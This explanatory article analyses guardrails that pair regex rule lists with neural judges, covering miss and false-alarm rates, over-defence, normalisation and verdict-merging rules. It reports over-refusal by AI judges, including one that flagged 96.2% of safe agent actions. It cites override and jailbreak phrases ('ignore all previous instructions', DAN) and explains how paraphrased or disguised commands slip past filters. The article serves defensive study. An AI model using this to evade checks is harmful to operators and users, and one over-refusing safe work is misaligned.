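# Failure modes of guardrails that combine symbolic rules with neural judges

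## What a combined guardrail is and how a message passes through it

A guardrail is a check outside a language model that can block or rewrite an input, an output or an agent's action, or escalate it to a person or another check. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a guardrail is separate software that an operator can change without retraining the model. Companies use guardrails to stop abusive content, personal data leaks and prompt injection, an attack in which text contains instructions meant to override the operator's.

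Many guardrails combine a rule layer with a neural judge. The rule layer consists of regular expressions ("regex", or search patterns for text), word lists and hand-written policies. It is deterministic, meaning that the same text always gets the same answer, and a person can read the line that produced the answer. The judge may be a classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into classes, or a general chat model that receives the text with a written policy and returns a verdict. The layers of a guardrail and the logic that joins them form a stack.

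### Counting the errors

A guardrail can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful case that it lets through, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. A false alarm is a harmless case that it blocks or flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags. A confusion table shows both errors alongside the correct decisions.

For *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), published by the software company Red Hat, an engineer tested seven attack prompts and six harmless ones. Each of the 13 prompts went through a list of 35 regular expressions and then through a small classifier for prompt injection.

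| Check | Attacks blocked | Attacks allowed (misses) | Harmless prompts blocked (false alarms) | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 regular expressions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Classifier | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The regular expressions have a miss rate of 4/7, or 57%, and a false-alarm rate of 4/6, or 67%. The classifier has a miss rate of 1/7, or 14%, and no false alarms. These rates only illustrate the arithmetic. Red Hat warns that 13 prompts are too few for any conclusion, and the engineer picked eight of them to show where the patterns fail.

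The two rates have different denominators, which matters when harmful messages are rare. NVIDIA's documentation page *Guardrails Configuration* gives a planning example in which 2% of requests are unsafe, so 10,000 messages would include 200 harmful ones and 9,800 harmless ones. A 5% false-alarm rate would block 490 harmless messages, more than twice the total number of harmful ones.

### Where the checks sit

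NeMo Guardrails, the toolkit in Red Hat's example, is open-source software from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a proxy, a program that sits between the user and the model and handles everything that passes in either direction. Its individual checks are called rails. Developers write the rules for a conversation in Colang, a small language made for the purpose, and can later read and edit them, which they can't do with behaviour trained into a model. In 2023 the toolkit's moderation rails were prompts asking a capable language model to vet the text. The toolkit now also includes regex rails, trained classifiers and connections to outside services. NVIDIA released the latest version, 0.25.0, on 19 November 2026, according to *nemoguardrails*, a page of download statistics on pepy.tech.

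NVIDIA sorts the rails into five types by when they run. Input rails run when the user's message arrives. Dialog rails steer the conversation, for instance by choosing a prepared reply for a certain topic. Retrieval rails run after the application fetches passages from a knowledge base to help the model answer. Execution rails run before and after a tool call, such as a database query or a payment. Output rails run on the model's answer before the user gets it. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* explains that a rail can alter text as well as reject it. For example, an input rail might mask a phone number and let the rest of the message through.

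Retrieved text needs its own check because it can contain instructions the user never typed, and tool calls need one because they have effects outside the conversation. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes placing the rails at a gateway through which all of a company's agents reach their tools, so one set of rules covers every agent. Red Hat still labels that feature a preview and advises against using it in production.

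The position of a check also affects how much text a single block removes. When a passage from the knowledge base matches a pattern, the regex rail removes that passage and keeps the others, according to NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*. The classifier rail treats all the retrieved passages as one text and clears the whole set if it finds a blocked label anywhere, according to NVIDIA's *HuggingFace Classifier Integration*. If one of ten passages is suspicious, the model loses only that passage with the regex rail but all ten with the classifier rail.

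### One message, two rails

Red Hat suggests configuring two input rails, the regex rail followed by the classifier rail. NeMo Guardrails runs them in the listed order unless the developer asks for parallel execution. Suppose a user of a help-desk chatbot asks how to turn off a filter stuck on a webcam picture, which is one of the six harmless prompts in Red Hat's test.

Suppose also that the rule layer contains a single pattern, the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", as it did when Red Hat's engineer began. The regex rail compares the text of the message with the pattern and returns three fields: `is_match`, which is true or false; the text itself; and a list of the patterns that matched. Here `is_match` is false and the list is empty, so the message moves on. In Red Hat's run, the single-pattern rail took about 6 milliseconds.

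The classifier rail receives the same text. Its model assigns a score between 0 and 1 to a label, and the configuration specifies which labels block a message and how high the score must be. Red Hat's engineer set the label to "INJECTION" and the threshold to 0.5. The webcam question passes, so the main model writes an answer, and any output rails check it before it reaches the user.

Suppose the list of 35 patterns now replaces the single pattern. One of them covers phrases like "turn off the filter", since attackers sometimes ask a model to switch off its safeguards. The regex rail returns a match along with the pattern responsible, NeMo Guardrails aborts the process, and the user reads "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." The classifier would have allowed the question but never receives it. Red Hat recommends only "targeted" patterns for the front position, where no later check can correct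 a false alarm.

A block by the classifier rail produces the same sentence, so the user can't tell which check blocked the message or why. In Red Hat's sample responses, the operator can find the name of the rail that blocked the message in the result, and the matching pattern or the classifier's label and score in the logs.

Combining two rails can cause trouble when the same verdict means opposite things in each. In NVIDIA's descriptions of the two rails, "true" from the regex rail means that it found something bad, while "true" from the classifier rail means that the text may pass. A developer who joined them by hand had to remember this difference. Version 0.24.0 introduced a common format to replace such conventions. In this format, described in NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, a rail returns one of three decisions: allow, block or transform, the last of which replaces part of the text. The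 rail can also return a reason and supporting data, such as a score. The developer sets what the user sees separately, elsewhere in the configuration.

Sometimes a rail produces no usable verdict. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 list two fixes for such cases. Earlier versions could count a content-safety reply as a passed check when they failed to parse it. They could also report a pass when the rails a caller had requested could not run on the message. Both faults were in the code around the checks, and testing only the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed them.

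### Llama Guard, a judge that takes its policy as input

Red Hat's classifier looks only for prompt injection. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a language model that labels text against a list of hazard categories. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe the original version in *Llama Guard*. They built it by further training the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, on conversations that Meta's red team had labelled. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The full set held 13,997 prompts and responses, and the researchers kept a quarter of them for evaluation. The six hazard categories were violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

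Each request to the model has four parts: an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, a list of categories with a description of what each forbids and permits, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model replies "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the codes of the violated categories. The verdict is a single token (the unit in which a language model reads and writes text), so a developer can also use that token's probability as a score and set a threshold on it.

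To make the model follow whatever list of categories it received, Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories from some training prompts. In other examples, they removed every category that the conversation violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". An operator can therefore adapt the judge to a new policy by editing the prompt. But the model has also learned to pass content that fits no listed category, so forgetting a category in the prompt has much the same effect as leaving an entry out of a word list.

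The Llama Guard family has grown since 2023. The latest version appears to be Llama Guard 4. SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools* reported at its release that it handles images as well as text. The documentation page *Llama Guard*, from Mozilla.ai, which maintains a common interface to many such models, lists the 14 current categories. They come from the industry consortium MLCommons and range from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters.

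NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration* describes three steps for adding Llama Guard to NeMo Guardrails. The developer adds the model and its network address to the configuration file, adds the Llama Guard check to the input rails, output rails or both, and writes the prompts that contain the hazard categories. The check then returns whether the text may pass and which categories it violates, if any. If the text may not pass, the bot refuses and the process stops. An NVIDIA tutorial tests such a setup with a question about planning a theft, and the expected reply is the same stock refusal that a regex match triggers.

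NVIDIA's example configuration still specifies the 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. A developer who copies it gets the oldest judge in the family, and the stack's behaviour towards users would not make that obvious.

### Why builders combine the two

Speed is the usual argument for putting rules in front. Red Hat measured about 6 milliseconds for the regex rail and roughly 90 for a query to the classifier on a laptop. (The comparison is rough, since the 6 milliseconds cover only the time inside a rail with one pattern.) A match lets the stack "fail fast", in Red Hat's phrase, and skip the slower check. How much time that saves depends on how often the rules block. If *b* is the share of messages that they block, the average checking time is

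time for the rules + (1 − *b*) × time for the judge.

With Red Hat's figures and *b* at 2%, that comes to 6 + 0.98 × 90, or about 94 milliseconds, slightly slower than the classifier alone. The rules save time on average only if they block more than 6/90 of messages, about one in fifteen. With a large language model that takes a full second to judge a message, the break-even point falls to 0.6%. The rules are therefore likely to save time when the judge is slow or the traffic is hostile, but unlikely to when the judge is a small classifier and the traffic is ordinary.

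Regex rails run inside the guardrail's own process and call no model. In self-check rails, a chat model answers yes or no under a written policy. Red Hat notes that these rails make an additional model call for every input or output they check, which takes time and tokens. Running the rules first therefore saves one of those calls for each message a rule blocks.

Auditability may be the stronger reason. When a regex rail blocks a message, the log contains the exact pattern, so an auditor can read it and confirm that nine digits in the layout of a US Social Security number will always trigger it. The classifier's log might contain a label and a score of 0.92, from which the auditor can tell how strongly the model responded but not what it responded to. Llama Guard's category codes fall in between, since they identify the relevant part of the policy without identifying the words that led to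 the verdict.

The judge can take meaning into account, which the rules cannot. The pattern that blocks the webcam question cannot distinguish a camera filter from a safety filter. In Red Hat's test, the patterns also let through all four of the less direct attacks, while the classifier blocked three of them.

Rebedea and colleagues found early evidence that several checks work better than one. They tested moderation rails around OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests. The model alone blocked 93% of the harmful requests. Adding both an input rail and an output rail raised that to nearly 99%, but 2% of the helpful requests were also blocked. Both rails were language-model judges, so the result supports checking at two places but doesn't show whether rules and judges complement each other.

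Builders often go further and assume that the errors of separate layers multiply. Let *m*₁ be the miss rate of the rules and *m*₂ that of the judge. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer misses, would then be

*m*₁ × *m*₂.

Rules that miss 20% of harmful messages and a judge that misses 10% would together miss 2%, and a third layer that misses 10% would reduce this to 0.2%. Multiplying the miss rates this way assumes that the layers err independently, meaning that a harmful message that gets past the rules is no more likely than any other harmful message to get past the judge. This assumption has to be tested by measuring real layers.

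### Where the combination can fail

A message on its way through a stack meets six points at which things can go wrong:

1. Each layer brings its own errors, from patterns that match innocent phrases to judges that let an attack through.
2. The merging rule, the logic that turns several verdicts into one decision, can lower the number of misses while raising the number of false alarms, or the reverse.
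3. Rules and judges can return opposite verdicts on the same message, because they apply different definitions of harm or work from different parts of the text.
4. The order of the checks can change the outcome, since an early block or rewrite determines what the later layers receive.
5. The layers can miss the same cases, in which event the joint miss rate is higher than multiplication predicts.
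6. Rules that catch the familiar cases can hide drift in the judge behind them, that is, a change over time in its error rates.

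## What rules and judges each get wrong on their own

Each layer of a guardrail has its own typical errors. Red Hat tested a set of 35 regular expressions and a neural classifier on 13 prompts. The classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a compact language model that developers use to sort text. It has about 200 million parameters, and the security company ProtectAI trained it to recognise prompt injection. The regular expressions made eight errors and the classifier made one, but the sample was too small to support conclusions.

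In a larger test, described in *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (September 2026), Red Hat ran the same two checks on a benchmark that combines several public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts.

| | 35 regular expressions | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught (recall) | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Attacks missed | 83.5% | 17.7% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 3.3% | 2.3% |
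| Correct verdicts overall | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Median time per prompt | 13.7 ms | 45.2 ms |

The regular expressions have a far lower false-alarm rate here than in the small test, where it was 67%, because Red Hat's engineer had picked four of that test's six harmless prompts to trip the patterns. Their miss rate is higher here, at 83.5% compared with 57% in the small test.

The rules were 51% accurate, which Red Hat compares to a coin flip. When they did block a prompt they were usually right, since 87% of the prompts they blocked were attacks. But the published figures imply that about 57% of all the prompts were attacks, so a guardrail that blocked every prompt would have been more accurate than the rules, at 57%. Red Hat warns that such a guardrail would get a perfect score on a test made up only of attacks. When both checks run together, the two error rates depend on the rule for merging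 their results.

### Rules match characters

A regular expression matches characters regardless of their meaning, so it blocks harmless text that contains a listed sequence and passes harmful requests phrased without one.

Programmers call the first fault the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. In 1996 a filter at the internet provider AOL stopped the town's residents from registering. Red Hat's list has the same weakness. One of its patterns matches "act as", because attackers often ask a model to act as an unrestricted character. The pattern doesn't require "act" to be a whole word, so it would also block "Can you send me the contract as a PDF?"

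The usual fix is to add a word-boundary marker, which makes a pattern match only whole words. Another pattern in the list has one and looks for DAN, the name of a well-known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). But the rail ignores case, so it would block a request to draft an email to a colleague called Dan. Word boundaries prevent matches inside longer words, but they don't help when a word has several uses. In Red Hat's small test, the list blocked four harmless prompts, which were about a laptop's recovery mode, the original version of a settings file, a webcam filter and a role-playing game. All four contained a listed phrase as whole words, used in an ordinary sense.

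How often such false alarms occur depends on what users talk about. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a small set of keywords and patterns for detecting prompt injection. The set flagged none of 1,848 ordinary harmless prompts, but it flagged 337 of 1,472 (22.9%) harmless prompts that discuss subjects such as security, prompt injection or system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model). A shop's help desk would probably see a rate near zero, while an assistant for software developers could come much closer to 22.9%.

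### Normalising text before matching

Two spellings can look alike but be different strings, so a pattern that matches one can miss the other. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. A Red Hat engineer confirmed that a rail with one pattern let a spelling variant through.

Normalisation reduces this problem by rewriting text into a standard form before the rules run. A normaliser might convert everything to lower case, store each accented letter in one agreed way, or remove accents, so that one pattern covers many spellings. However, this can make different words identical. Removing the tilde from the Spanish word *año* ("year") produces *ano* ("anus"), so a filter that strips accents before checking a list of vulgar words would block New Year's greetings.

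Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, measured what a normaliser contributes. AgentTrust is a guardrail that checks each tool call an AI agent proposes, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), against 170 rules before the call runs. Commands have even more equivalent forms than prose. For example, a script can store a folder's name in a variable and later delete the folder using the variable. A rule that matches the folder's name only next to the delete command will miss this. AgentTrust's normaliser performs nine kinds of rewriting, including filling in the values of variables, replacing abbreviations with the commands they represent and decoding escaped characters. It never runs any part of a command, since that could do the damage the guardrail should prevent.

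The rules then examine the original command *a* together with the set *N*(*a*) of rewritten versions, and the most severe result counts:

severity(*a*) = the maximum of severity(*x*) over all *x* in {*a*} ∪ *N*(*a*).

An extra version can never lower this maximum, so the normaliser cannot cause a miss. It could cause a false alarm, because an extra version can raise the maximum.

Yang ran an ablation, switching off one component of AgentTrust at a time to measure its effect. The test set had 630 scenarios, including 344 dangerous actions that the guardrail should block. About 95 of the scenarios had disguised commands. AgentTrust's rules missed 22 of the dangerous actions (6.4%) with the normaliser and 54 (15.7%) without it. Removing the normaliser also reduced the number of correct verdicts across all 630 scenarios by 32, the same as the number of additional misses, which suggests that it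 had caused no false alarms on this test set. The normaliser added almost no time. On a second benchmark of 300 scenarios, few of which had disguised commands, the miss rate was 5.4% with or without it.

The 6.4% is probably too low for attacks that are new to AgentTrust, because when one of the 630 scenarios exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The gap between 6.4% and 15.7% is more reliable, because both runs used the same rules. But the same person wrote the normaliser and assembled the scenarios, so the disguises may resemble those the normaliser was built to undo.

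### What a list leaves out

For comparison, Yang wrote a blocklist of 50 regular expressions for well-known dangerous commands. It raised no false alarms on either benchmark. On its own, it stopped only 51 of the 344 dangerous actions in the 630 scenarios, missing 85.2%, and it missed 88.4% in the 300. Such a list could still be useful alongside a judge if it caught cases that the judge misses.

Narrow patterns explain both results, since a pattern that matches only one well-known command will rarely match anything else. Broader patterns don't necessarily solve the problem. Red Hat's list raised false alarms and still missed more than 80% of attacks. Shire and Kim's rule set caught only 3.5% of the attacks in their main test. A chat model had paraphrased nearly 40% of those attacks from existing ones, which made them hard for any list of fixed phrases to catch.

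Adding rules helps when their author can anticipate the cases they will face. Yang ran older versions of AgentTrust on the benchmark of 300 scenarios. A version with 22 rules gave the correct verdict in 44.3% of them, one with 68 rules in 94.0%, and one with 86 rules in 97.7%. The next version, with 170 rules, scored 97.0%. Some of the early gain came from a fix to how the software handled severity levels. Yang had also used these scenarios to develop the rules, so the figures partly measure how well the rules fit cases Yang already knew.

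A guardrail also needs a verdict for actions the list doesn't mention. By default, AgentTrust allows any action that matches no rule or risk pattern, so harmful actions missing from the list get through. An operator can change the default to escalation, but a human reviewer would then have to check every unmatched action, and most of them would be harmless.

Rules stay in use despite these gaps because they cost little to run. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for hidden instructions to AI systems. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases because they judged trained detectors too expensive at that scale. They collected typical phrases from earlier research and reports, then varied the verbs, targets and other parts. The search would miss injections that use none of those phrases.

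### Judges that partly work like word lists

A classifier learns which features of a text go together with the label "attack". If the word "ignore" appears in many attacks and few harmless examples, relying on it reduces training errors, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Researchers call this reliance a shortcut and the resulting false alarms over-defence.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure it. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of harmless prompts and in a collection of attacks, and computed for each word *w*

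Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*_harmless(*w*) − *R*_attack(*w*),

where *R* is the word's rank and 1 is the most frequent. A large difference marks a word that is common in attacks and rare elsewhere. A chat model and three people with security expertise removed words that had nothing to do with attacks, which left 113 trigger words. The chat model GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third of them with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. Li and Liu checked the sentences by hand.

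In their tests, the ProtectAI classifier that Red Hat later used correctly judged 86.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but only 56.6% of the NotInject sentences. Three other open detectors got fewer than 6% of the NotInject sentences right, but they also flagged most of the ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words explain only part of their errors. Li and Liu also examined how the ProtectAI model processed a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Its attention weights, which govern how strongly each word influences the processing of the others, were concentrated on "ignore", and the model classified the question as an attack.

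Attention weights are weak evidence about causes. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, which deleted the trigger words from 113 harmless prompts containing three such words each. The ProtectAI classifier flagged 53.9% of the original prompts and 23.8% of the edited ones, so more than half of its false alarms on these prompts depended on the trigger words. It still flagged the edited prompts at a rate well above its rate on ordinary text, so other features of the prompts must have contributed.

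Together these studies provide false-alarm rates for one classifier on six kinds of harmless text:

| Harmless text | Flagged by the ProtectAI classifier |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Red Hat's large benchmark | 2.3% |
| Ordinary prompts in the over-defence studies | 13.8% |
| Prompts about security and related subjects | 21.6% |
| NotInject sentences, with one to three trigger words | 43.4% |
| Prompts with three trigger words | 53.9% |
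| The same prompts without the trigger words | 23.8% |

The 21.6% comes from Shire and Kim, whose keyword rules flagged 22.9% of the same prompts. On this kind of text the trained judge raised about as many false alarms as a plain word list. It was much better at finding attacks, catching 85.8% in the main test against the list's 3.5%. (Equal rates don't mean that both flagged the same prompts.)

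Shire and Kim also trained a simpler detector whose workings anyone can read. It computes

score = σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …),

where each *x* measures how prominent a word or pair of words is in the text, each *w* is a learned weight, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Such a judge is a word list with weights. Apart from some very common words, the heaviest weights went to terms such as "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden". The detector gave a score of 0.72 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. A request for help with writing a system prompt that resists takeover got 0.85. Shire and Kim suspect that larger neural detectors rely on similar associations, but they present this as a hypothesis.

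Raising the threshold doesn't remove these errors. When Shire and Kim trained their own DeBERTa model, it wrongly gave about a third of the harmless security prompts scores of 0.9 or more. A threshold high enough to allow most of those prompts would also have let many more attacks through.

### How far training can repair over-defence

Li and Liu tried to repair the fault in their own detector. They fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so the detector was treating any token it flagged as suspicious in itself. The flagged tokens were, in effect, a word list inside the judge. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using these tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with the sentences included. Its accuracy on NotInject rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%.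 Li, Liu and colleagues later published the work under a new name, *PIGuard* (2025).

Shire and Kim had less success with a similar remedy. They added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data of their DeBERTa model. Its false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections of real conversations and instructions. The model had apparently learned only to stop flagging prompts written in one style. Li and Liu's result may have the same weakness, because the same chat model wrote both their extra training sentences and the NotInject test, following the same instructions.

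Some newer judges do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite model flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the rates were 0% and 3.5%. Neither Google's ShieldGemma nor LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged any.

A judge can also have a low false-alarm rate because it flags few injections at all. In Li and Liu's test, Llama Guard 3 correctly passed 99.7% of the benign prompts in NotInject but caught only 28.3% of the attacks. The smaller 1B version caught 42% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's test. Llama Guard's usual hazard categories cover harmful content, not attempts to take over a model.

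### Sensitivity to wording and format

A chat model's verdicts as a judge can change with its prompt. Yang ran DeepSeek-V3 with a short prompt that asked for one of four verdicts on an agent's action, and with a different prompt in the self-check rail of NeMo Guardrails. The model flagged 7.5% of the safe actions in the 300 scenarios with the short prompt and 96.2% in the rail. It missed no dangerous actions in the rail, but only because it blocked nearly everything.

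Yang blames the fact that the rail was designed for chatbots, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm. But the model was the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the prompt's wording, the answers it allowed or the code that interpreted the reply. The experiment can't separate these. An operator who replaces the prompt or the wrapper should expect different error rates, even if the model stays the same.

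Refining a judge's instructions doesn't always make it more accurate. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes six rounds of work on a judge that rated software quality on a five-point scale. With the original instructions, the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 46.3% of 54 code repositories. Four rounds of stricter definitions, score limits and checking steps left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the criteria the same but had the judge write its reasons before its score. Agreement rose to 51.9%, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points. Wahi's explanation is that when a model has to give its score first, it then produces reasons to fit that score.

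The evidence is thin because the improvement over the original instructions amounts to three repositories, and another model produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54. The order of the answer is still worth testing in guardrails, because Llama Guard outputs its verdict before the violated categories. Writing out reasons first would make it slower.

A classifier like ProtectAI's has no written instructions, but it can react to the format of the text it checks. Shire and Kim repackaged 333 of their harmless prompts by wrapping each one in JSON (a data format that many tools use for their output), padding it with other text, or putting an official-looking line in front. The ProtectAI classifier flagged 45% of the repackaged prompts, about twice its rate on the full set of unchanged security prompts. A guardrail that checks what tools return to an agent routinely receives text packaged in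 these ways.

### Leniency and missing context

A judge can detect a danger and still rate it as harmless. In one of Wahi's cases, a program kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash it under load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained passwords in its source code and silently discarded every error. The judge also gave that one 4, having found the error-handling code but wrongly described it as defensive.

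Wahi's judges can also be too strict about minor details. One judge failed an AI agent's contract review because the agent had not flagged a stray punctuation mark, although it had correctly flagged an illegal three-year term in the same clause. These judges graded software and contracts, so the cases show only that the bias exists in language models. A guardrail judge with the same bias would let through harmful text that looked orderly and professional.

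Judges tend towards caution when they lack context. In Yang's tests, DeepSeek-V3 flagged routine commands such as copying files to a staging server, where developers try out software before release. Whether such a command is safe depends on what the server is for and who may change it, and the judge had no information about either. Yang suggests adding the project's policy and a description of its servers to the prompt.

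Rules can encode some of that knowledge if their author has it. On the 300 scenarios, AgentTrust's rules flagged 3 of 133 safe actions, and DeepSeek-V3 flagged 10. The rules had an advantage because Yang had developed them on the same scenarios, but they still missed 7 of the 129 dangerous actions, while DeepSeek-V3 missed 3.

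## How verdicts are merged, and what merging does to errors

An operator who runs both rules and a judge has to decide what happens when only one of them flags an action. This decision, called the merging rule, can change the guardrail's error rates by several percentage points even when the rules and the judge stay the same.

### Six merging rules

The simplest strict rule is to block if any layer blocks. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a guardrail with four gates. Three run before the main model answers, and the fourth checks the answer. A danger verdict from any gate stops the turn, and the operator can trace each block to one named gate. The opposite rule is to block only if all layers do, which protects users from a layer that raises many false alarms.

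Guardrails with more than two verdicts often rank them and apply the most severe. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail for groups of AI agents, the ranking from strictest to mildest is block, confirmation, reflection, allow. Confirmation pauses an action until the user approves it, while reflection sends the agent feedback without stopping it. A fixed ranking makes the merge deterministic and avoids another model call to settle disagreements. With only two verdicts, applying the most severe one means blocking if any layer blocks.

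*CARE* (2026) presents a checker for shell commands that computes a weighted sum of four scores. One score comes from a bank of 139 rules and has a weight of 0.30. The other three have weights of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10. In the default mode, a total of 0.15 produces a warning and 0.35 a denial. A perfect match with a rule adds 0.30, so on its own it produces only a warning.

The checker also weights rules by their source. A rule based on MITRE's attack catalogue has full weight, but a manually written one has a weight of 0.60 and can add at most 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 to the score. In a mode where warnings start at 0.20, the checker would provisionally allow a command that matched such a rule and raised no other score, even if the operator wrote the rule because that command should never run.

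A weighted score can combine weak signals that no single layer would act on, but it can also dilute a strong one. If one gate gives a score of 0.95 and three others give 0.05, the average is 0.275, and a stack with a threshold of 0.5 lets the message through. *Cognitive Firewall* avoids this by having its gates return labels instead of scores.

Another option is to go through the checks in order and apply the first one that covers the case. This lets a developer put specific exceptions before general rules, such as allowing deletions in a temporary folder before blocking them everywhere else.

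The last option is a hard override, in which rules can make the model's verdict stricter but never more lenient. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a model labels a user's text "safe", "review" or "block", and rules then check the text for banned words, phone numbers and email addresses. Any match raises the label to "block". In one example, the model labels a promotional comment "safe", but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. The record keeps both the model's reasoning and the rule's for auditors.

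### The same problem in access control

Software that controls access to files and records also has to merge verdicts, because several policies can cover the same request. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines a standard language for such policies. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, who turned the standard's English descriptions into formal definitions, list four standard "combining algorithms". Deny-overrides denies a request if any policy denies it, and permit-overrides permits a request if any policy permits it. First-applicable uses the decision of the first policy that applies, and only-one-applicable returns an error if more than one policy applies.

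| Merging rule in a guardrail | Closest XACML algorithm | Effect of adding a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Block if any layer blocks | Deny-overrides | Misses fall or stay the same; false alarms rise or stay the same |
| Block only if all layers block | Permit-overrides | Misses rise or stay the same; false alarms fall or stay the same |
| Most severe verdict counts | Deny-overrides with more than two levels | As for "any" |
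| Hard override to "block" | Deny-overrides | As for "any" |
| First applicable rule decides | First-applicable | Depends on the layer's place in the order |
| Weighted score | None | Depends on the weights and thresholds |

Ramli and her co-authors wanted formal definitions because prose is easy to misinterpret. The rule "the strictest verdict counts", for instance, doesn't specify what happens when a check returns nothing. In a draft successor to XACML, OASIS defines four possible decisions: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate (the evaluation failed) and NotApplicable (no policy covers the request). A regular expression that finds no match is closest to NotApplicable, since not containing a listed phrase is little evidence that a message is safe.

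A guardrail has to allow or block, so it also needs a default. The version of the standard published by the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2013) includes two algorithms that always produce a definite answer. Permit-unless-deny allows anything that no policy denies, as AgentTrust does by default. Deny-unless-permit requires explicit permission, which suits an agent with a short list of approved tools.

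### The arithmetic of "any" and "all"

If either layer can block and the two err independently, the stack's miss rate is the product *m*₁ × *m*₂ of their miss rates. A harmless case gets through only when both layers allow it, so with false-alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ the stack has

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂).

If both layers have to block, the two formulas swap roles:

miss rate = 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂)

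false-alarm rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂.

Real layers may not err independently, but their individual rates still limit the result. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the shares of attacks that the layers catch. Under "any", the stack catches at least as many attacks as its better layer does alone. It catches at most the sum of the two shares, which happens when no attack triggers both layers:

max(*r*₁, *r*₂) ≤ recall under "any" ≤ min(1, *r*₁ + *r*₂).

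Under "all", the stack catches only the attacks that trigger both layers, so

max(0, *r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1) ≤ recall under "all" ≤ min(*r*₁, *r*₂).

The same limits hold for false alarms, with *f* in place of *r*.

Red Hat tested its 35 regular expressions and the ProtectAI classifier separately on the large benchmark. It did not measure the combined stack, so everything below the first row of this table is a calculation from the separate results.

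| | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone (measured) | 82.3% | 2.3% |
| "Any", if the layers err independently | 85.2% | 5.5% |
| "Any", bounds without that assumption | 82.3% to 98.8% | 3.3% to 5.6% |
| "All", if the layers err independently | 13.6% | 0.1% |
| "All", bounds without that assumption | 0% to 16.5% | 0% to 2.3% |

Assuming independence, the "any" rule raises recall by about 3 percentage points and more than doubles the false alarms. Accuracy on the benchmark would rise only from 88.9% to about 89.2%. But more than half of the benchmark's prompts are attacks, while only 200 of 10,000 messages are unsafe in NVIDIA's planning example. With that traffic, adding the regular expressions would catch about 6 more attacks and block about 320 more harmless messages, or about 55 for each extra attack. The bounds range from 33 more attacks caught with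 104 more false alarms to no more attacks caught with 327 more false alarms.

Whether such a trade is worth making depends on the relative cost of the two errors. If *h* is the share of harmful messages, adding a layer pays off when one miss costs more than

(1 − *h*)/*h* × (rise in the false-alarm rate)/(fall in the miss rate)

false alarms. With Red Hat's rates and *h* at 2%, the answer is again about 55.

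Red Hat advises putting only targeted patterns in front of the classifier, not all 35. Yang's blocklist of 50 well-known dangerous commands is closer to that advice. It raised no false alarms on the 321 safe actions in Yang's two benchmarks, though its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 1%. If the list's false-alarm rate, *f*₁, is zero, the stack's rate under "any" equals the judge's own, whether or not the layers err independently. How much such a list adds depends on whether the judge would have caught the same commands anyway.

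When a guardrail flags a message if any layer flags it, each added layer brings its own false alarms. Four independent gates that each flag 2% of harmless messages would together flag 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, of them. A developer who adds the gates one at a time may overlook the total increase because each gate adds no more than 2 percentage points.

### When a check returns nothing

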